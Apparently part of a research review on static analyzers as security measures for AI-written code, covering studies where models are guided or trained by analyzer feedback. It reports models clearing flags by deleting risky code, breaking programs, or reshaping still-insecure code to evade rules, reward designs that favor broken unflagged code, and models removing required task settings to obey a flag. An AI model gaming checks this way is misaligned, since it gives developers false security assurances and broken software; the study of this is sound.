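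The sanitizers and ESBMC both look for real faults, yet they mostly flagged different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. This is partly because ESBMC often ran out of time or couldn't read the code.

We can allow for this by counting only the 2,162 programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict. ESBMC flagged 59% of these programs, and 55% of the 219 among them that the sanitizers had flagged. Programs with a sanitizer error were therefore no more likely to fail ESBMC's check.

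One of the study's examples helps explain this. A program reads a number *n* and later computes *n* − 1. ESBMC reported an overflow when *n* is the most negative number the computer can store. The task's inputs never include that number, so no test could trigger the error. ESBMC's analysis doesn't account for a task's limits on input, and integer overflow accounts for 61% of the programs it flagged.

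In the other example, the sanitizer caught a counter that overflows after about two billion steps of a loop. ESBMC had reported success, but the researchers had set it to examine only the first ten steps, so "success" meant only that no error occurs within those steps. Examining more would have taken longer, and even with this limit ESBMC reached a verdict on only 39.9% of all the programs.

At first, ESBMC failed to read 90% of the human programs but only 23% of Gemma's, mainly because contest programmers often begin with a shortcut line that the tool can't handle. The researchers replaced that line and made two other harmless edits, which cut the failure rate for human programs to 21.5%. The share of programs on which ESBMC reaches a verdict still varies by source, from 33% for Gemma to 59% for people, so the researchers treat the ESBMC comparison as descriptive.

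The sanitizers provide the strongest evidence of the three, since each report records an error that occurred on a real input. But the inputs were ordinary contest tests, not attacks, and an overflowing counter in a contest program may be harmless. The human programs also had an advantage, because the researchers chose solutions the contest had accepted but kept whatever each model wrote.

Among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 by the models (1.8%) and 27 of 748 by people (3.6%), which reverses the ranking. These are small numbers, and only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the models' successes may come mostly from easier tasks. Still, the study does not support the view that the models' code has more memory errors than human code once programs that fail any test are discarded.

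## What happens when models are steered or trained by the analyzer

In most of the experiments so far, researchers scanned programs that a model had finished, so the analyzer's errors distorted the score but did not change the code. Developers can also give the analyzer's report to the model and ask for a revision, or train a model to write code that the analyzer flags less often. In both cases, the model's code changes to satisfy the analyzer's rules, even where those rules are wrong.

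According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The 100 invented programs from the first section show how this applies to security scores. The analyzer flagged 30 of them, of which 20 were insecure, and missed another 20 insecure ones. If the model now revises every flagged program until the analyzer reports nothing, the security score rises from 70% to 100%, whether or not the revisions fix anything. The number of secure programs rises from 60 to 80 if every revision makes its program secure, but stays at 60 if the revisions only stop the analyzer from flagging the programs.

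The original flags were evidence of insecurity because the model had written its code without regard to the rules, and insecure programs matched them more often than secure ones did. Revising the code until no flags remain weakens this correlation, because the process accepts any change that clears a flag, and there is often an easier change than fixing the flaw.

### Four ways for a flag to disappear

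The SQL injection example, `find_order`, could lose its flag in any of these ways:

| What happens | `find_order` afterward | Works? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fixes the flaw | Passes the order number as a parameter | Yes | Yes |
| The model drops the risky function | Never queries the database | No | Yes, but useless |
| The program breaks | Has a syntax error | No | Nothing to attack |
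| The code changes form and stays insecure | No longer matches the rule, but a visitor can still alter the command | Yes | No |

Only the last row describes evasion, which can happen without the model intending it. A model may try several rewrites without understanding the flaw, and a process that stops at the first version the analyzer doesn't flag will sometimes stop at one that still has the flaw but no longer matches the rule.

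The analyzer reports nothing in all four cases. Functional tests can reveal a dropped function or a broken program, but detecting evasion requires a separate security check. The score can also improve without any gain in security when flags disappear from programs that were already secure.

### Guiding a model while it writes

Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model an analyzer's findings. In two of their own design, called Comment and Steering, Semgrep runs each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep flags any code, the system deletes that code and has the model continue from there with a warning. In Comment, the warning is a code comment containing Semgrep's message. In Steering, the warning goes at the end of the prompt, with a recommended fix that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't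 conflict with the task. If the same flag returns, the model starts writing the program over, because an early decision, such as importing a certain package, tends to lead it back to the same code.

The team also tested FDSP, an earlier method that works on finished programs. The model proposes several fixes based on the analyzer's report and applies them until the analyzer reports nothing. FDSP normally uses Bandit, so the team added a version with Semgrep. With PromSec, the prompt-rewriting method, the model never sees Bandit's report. As a control, the team used Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own code without an analyzer.

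The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On RiskyPy, whose tasks tend to produce flagged code, each model was run with Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP, giving 12 comparisons with the unguided models. The share of programs that worked and had no flags rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to RiskyPy's independent judge, a language model, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 comparisons and fell in 7, though none of the drops was statistically significant.

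Qwen2.5-72B with the Semgrep version of FDSP shows how far the measures can diverge. The first row is calculated from Semgrep's flag rates.

| Share of all RiskyPy programs | Unguided | With Semgrep-driven repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by Semgrep | 25.1% | 90.4% |
| Working | 82.6% | 55.3% |
| Working, with no flags | 19.2% | 48.9% |
| Working and secure, according to the judge | 34.7% | 30.1% |

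Counting clean programs as secure would give a 65-point rise in the share of secure programs. Much of that rise comes from clean programs that didn't work, which grew from 5.9% to 41.5% of the total. Also requiring programs to work reduces the apparent gain to about 30 points. But only 30.1% of all programs were both working and secure, so at least 38% of the clean, working ones must have been insecure.

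The fall from 34.7% to 30.1% may be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the repairs did harm. Among programs that still worked, the secure share rose from 42% to 54%. The repairs may have made some programs safer, or they may have broken insecure programs more often than secure ones.

### Real gains and false alarms

Guidance did help DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Steering raised its share of working, secure programs on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%, and FDSP with Bandit raised it to 66.2%. The model wrote 1.7 times as many tokens with steering as it did without guidance, compared with 9.8 times as many with FDSP.

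Part of Steering's success may come from GPT-5.2's recommendations rather than from the analyzer. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyzer, though it needed 18.3 times the tokens. Comment, which passed on only Semgrep's message, left DeepSeek at 45.7%, below the unguided result, though this drop too could be due to chance.

Steering raised the share of clean, working programs by 47 points, about four times the gain in secure ones. Hidden flaws need not explain all of that difference, because the judge rated more than half of DeepSeek's flagged, working programs as already secure. Even if Steering had perfectly repaired every flagged program, the clean share would have risen by about 86 points and the secure share by only about 41.

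Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written under Steering with the unguided program for the same task to see what happened to individual flags. In the table below, which covers all three benchmarks, a case is one program and one rule that interrupted it. Each case gets the first outcome that applies.

| Outcome | Meaning | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
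| Did nothing | The rule still flags the program, or the unguided program was already secure | 60 | 220 | 204 |
| Broke | The unguided program worked and the guided one doesn't | 24 | 32 | 51 |
| Already broken | The unguided program didn't work either | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Silenced | The flag is gone and the program works, but it is insecure | 9 | 28 | 20 |
| Solved | The flag is gone, and the program works and is secure | 1 | 64 | 15 |
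| Total | | 106 | 354 | 320 |

The "silenced" category includes more than evasion. Each benchmark's security verdict applies to a whole program, so a case also counts as silenced if the model fixed the flagged flaw but an unrelated one remained. The 57 silenced cases, 7% of the total, are therefore an upper limit on evasion, and the number of solved cases is a lower limit on how often models fixed the flagged flaw.

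Whether Steering solved a problem or broke the program depended on the model and the kind of repair. One rule requires replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which is usually a small, local change. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2. Another rule flags `eval`, which runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 of these cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. The smaller Qwen model did no better than the larger one, so size made little difference within that family. DeepSeek is also newer and from another company, so it is hard to say why it did better.

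### Obeying a flag against the task

Servers in BaxBench must accept outside connections, but Semgrep has a rule against doing so. Steering's prompt told the models to put the task first, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule interrupted them and the application written without guidance had worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human developers who get too many false alarms tend to ignore them instead, which leaves the code intact.

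For DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of BaxBench applications that attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Many applications resisted attack only because nobody could reach them. With FDSP and Bandit, no application from either Qwen model worked.

The outcome table probably understates this damage. It labels an application "did nothing" if the application was secure before guidance, even if guidance broke it. For this rule, the models removed the required setting from 79 working applications, but the table counts only 38 cases as "broke."

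Models don't always change code that the analyzer flags. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program determines at runtime, and many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing flags that conflict with the task before the model sees them, since telling the model to ignore them wasn't enough.

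### Security gains from deleted code

Dai and colleagues examined what remained of programs after four techniques had supposedly made them safer: PromSec, the training methods SVEN and SafeCoder, and CodeGuard+. CodeGuard+, introduced alongside the benchmark of the same name, adds security advice to the prompt and influences the model's choice of each token. Only PromSec is built around an analyzer's output, although Dai and colleagues also used analyzers' findings to choose the advice for CodeGuard+. The SVEN and SafeCoder papers had mainly used CodeQL to measure the methods' success.

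The team applied the techniques to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which had written 146 working programs for BigCodeBench that the analyzer flagged (a total calculated from the published percentages). The team then inspected every case in which the new version of a program had no flags but no longer worked.

| Technique | Programs that became clean but broken | Share of those with the risky code removed |
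|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 20 (14%) | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 (21%) | 68% |
| SVEN | 69 (47%) | 75% |
| PromSec | 63 (43%) | 92% |

In most of these cases, the flag disappeared because the new version lacked the code that did the risky part of the task. Other programs had turned into nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, or had nothing to do with the task. In about eight of the 183 cases, the new version still contained a vulnerability that the analyzers missed.

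These percentages don't measure the share of all security gains that comes from deletion, because the team inspected only programs that had stopped working. They also come from one fairly small model. The same techniques also broke between 28% and 70% of the programs that had been working and unflagged from the start.

Adding a second analyzer doesn't solve the problem, because neither analyzer can flag code that has been deleted. With GPT-3.5-turbo, PromSec reduced the share of programs that Bandit flagged from 25% to 15%. The share flagged by Bearer, which PromSec doesn't use, also fell, from 36% to 27%, which seemed to confirm the improvement. But the share that passed all tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed all tests and had no flags fell from 32% to 24%.

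The SafeCoder paper reported much more secure code with no loss of function, but it measured security and function on separate sets of tasks. Peng and colleagues retested SafeCoder on CWEval, which checks both on the same tasks. Training with SafeCoder reduced the share of CodeLlama-7B's answers that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Of the answers that worked, 45% were secure before the training and 48% after it, so the training mainly made the model worse at these tasks. Even when the model had 50 attempts, the training lowered the chance that at least one answer both worked and was secure from 58% to 24%.

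Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code while still being able to solve ordinary exercises. This would explain why separate benchmarks didn't reveal the loss, though the scores alone don't prove this explanation.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They used both CyberSecEval's analyzer-based score and CWEval's security tests to measure the effects of SafeCoder and ProSec, a method that trains on pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs.

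| Model | CyberSecEval, original | ProSec | SafeCoder | CWEval, original | ProSec | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% | 77.0% | 79.1% | 23.5% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% | 71.7% | 70.2% | 32.8% | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 33.6% | 27.4% | 19.5% |

Both methods raised the analyzer-based score of every model and lowered its score on the security tests. Broken code probably accounts for much of the disagreement, since a program that doesn't run is likely to fail a security test but gives an analyzer little to flag.

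### Turning flags into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, an automated process gives each a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, show how an analyzer can supply part of that reward:

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The security term is 1 if Bandit reports nothing and falls as findings accumulate. For the function term, a program gets 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. Programs get partial credit because small models fail nearly every test and would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

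With these weights, a program that fails every test can earn a higher reward than one that passes them all. A program that runs but prints a wrong answer to every test earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 if Bandit reports nothing. A program that passes every test, but whose findings reduce its security term to 0, earns 0.6, so training would favor the first program. Even a program with a syntax error earns 0.4 if Bandit reports nothing.

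Sijwali and Saha tried the idea on four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with only 20 prompts each. Bandit flagged none of the programs, though only 15% to 60% of them were valid Python, depending on the version. The security term was therefore always 1 and couldn't distinguish the versions. The average reward was 0.40 for three versions and 0.41 for the fourth, almost exactly what the security term alone contributes. Partial credit should have raised these averages (to at least 0.45 for a model with 45% valid programs, for example), so the reported figures seem to leave it out.

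Their earlier comparison of three larger models shows the same weakness. StarCoder2-7B had the best security result, with 99.7% of its programs clean, but only 20% were valid Python. DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model had the worst, with 96.3% clean, but 83% were valid.

### Training a separate judge

Wu and colleagues give three reasons not to use an analyzer as the reward. Its rules cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages. A thorough tool such as CodeQL is too slow when each training step produces thousands of answers. Many tools also need code that compiles, but the answer to a training task is often a single function. In their method, SecCoderX, an 8-billion-parameter language model judges each answer instead. They trained this judge on collections of known vulnerabilities, and while training the code-writing model, they give the judge the CWE that each task is likely to provoke.

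The judge's verdicts are only weak evidence of whether code is vulnerable. Across four test sets, it averaged 59% precision, 81% recall and an F1 of 0.68, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 0.66. If half the samples were vulnerable, it would flag about 81% of the vulnerable samples and 56% of the secure ones.

Replacing the analyzer doesn't remove the incentive to delete code, and Wu and colleagues note that empty code would always count as safe. They therefore compare each answer with the one the model gave before training:

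reward = *f* + *v* + *l* + *v* × *l* × (1 + *s*)

Here *f* is 1 for correct formatting, and *v* is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term *l* is 1 if the answer has roughly as many lines as the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The term *s* measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, from 0 to 1.

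A secure answer of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. An insecure answer of normal length earns 2. A nearly empty answer with no similarity to the original earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting the code earns less than leaving the flaw in.

On CWEval, SecCoderX raised the share of answers that passed the security tests for all three models, by 9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and less than 1 for CodeLlama-7B. CodeLlama-7B did slightly worse when function was also counted. Removing the length term lowered security by nearly 6 points on average but hardly changed function. It evidently didn't lead to the expected large number of empty programs, perhaps because the similarity term was still in place.

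### Reported and held-out security

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether progress on a security signal carries over to tests that the signal never uses. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote answers to CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them for up to five rounds, using feedback from one of four sources. CWEval's own tests stayed hidden until the end.

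One source was CodeQL. Another was a language model that judged the source code. The third, called attacker-only, was a language model that wrote security tests and decided what the correct results should be. The fourth was the researchers' own system, FALCON, in which a language model writes short scripts that give the program hostile input, without specifying the expected result. FALCON discards scripts that replace the code under test or carry out the harmful action themselves. It runs the rest and checks a record of what the program did, first with fixed rules and then, for unclear cases, with a language model.

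| Feedback | Change in programs the signal counts as secure | Change in working, secure programs on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model judging code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker-only tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The held-out tests didn't confirm the clear progress reported for the two methods that relied most on a language model's judgment. CodeQL's gain carried over, unlike most of the gains on RiskyPy, but it was small, at eight more working, secure programs out of 119. In a separate check on CWEval, CodeQL flagged only 34% of insecure cases, along with 18% of secure ones, so a model that relies on it will get no warning about most flaws.

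The results may differ from RiskyPy's because the model is newer, because CodeQL has data-flow rules, or because RiskyPy's tasks gave models many more flags to remove.

Le and colleagues tested the signals harder by training two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 655 tasks, with half the reward from functional tests and half from a security signal. The analyzer-based signal came from REAL, the method in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). The paper acknowledges that REAL's detectors rely on approximations and don't cover all types of weakness. Other signals came from SecCodePRM, a language model trained to score code security, and FALCON, which used only its fixed rules for training. The table gives the share of answers that were both working and secure on 164 held-out tasks. The team ran the experiments three times.

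| Security signal | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The training reward rose with all six signals, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have thought they were all working. When the smaller model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its reward kept rising while its held-out results got worse, as Goodhart's law would predict. Ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern, because training went through the tasks up to 50 times. But the FALCON runs used the same tasks and their held-out results held up better, which suggests the signal mattered.

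Analyzer findings still helped when combined with attacks. Adding REAL to FALCON raised the smaller model's result by 8 points and the larger one's by 2. Adding REAL to SecCodePRM brought a similar gain for both models, but the combination was no better than REAL alone.

The comparison probably favors FALCON somewhat, because the held-out tests also run the code and FALCON's developers carried out the study. Like other oracles based on attacks, FALCON can miss flaws. In another test, with coding agents working on whole projects, it raised the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

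### How often models evade analyzers

None of these studies counts how often models evade the analyzer. The silenced cases under Steering include programs with unrelated flaws, and the roughly eight missed vulnerabilities that Dai and colleagues found were in programs that had stopped working. Le and colleagues show that reported and actual security can diverge during training, but they don't show whether the models were deleting code, breaking it or writing insecure code that the signal missed.

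The models were also weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Lunghi and colleagues used small and medium models without the tools that coding agents have, and note that agents may respond to the analyzer's findings differently. A stronger model may repair more flaws properly, as DeepSeek did compared with the Qwen models, but it may also be better at finding other ways to satisfy a rule. It is therefore unknown how often current frontier models evade analyzers without being asked to. A model could also disguise a flaw on purpose, but these experiments provide no evidence about how often that happens.

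Measuring unprompted evasion would require a stricter definition than "silenced". Researchers would have to show that the same attack succeeds against a working program both before and after the analyzer's flag disappears.
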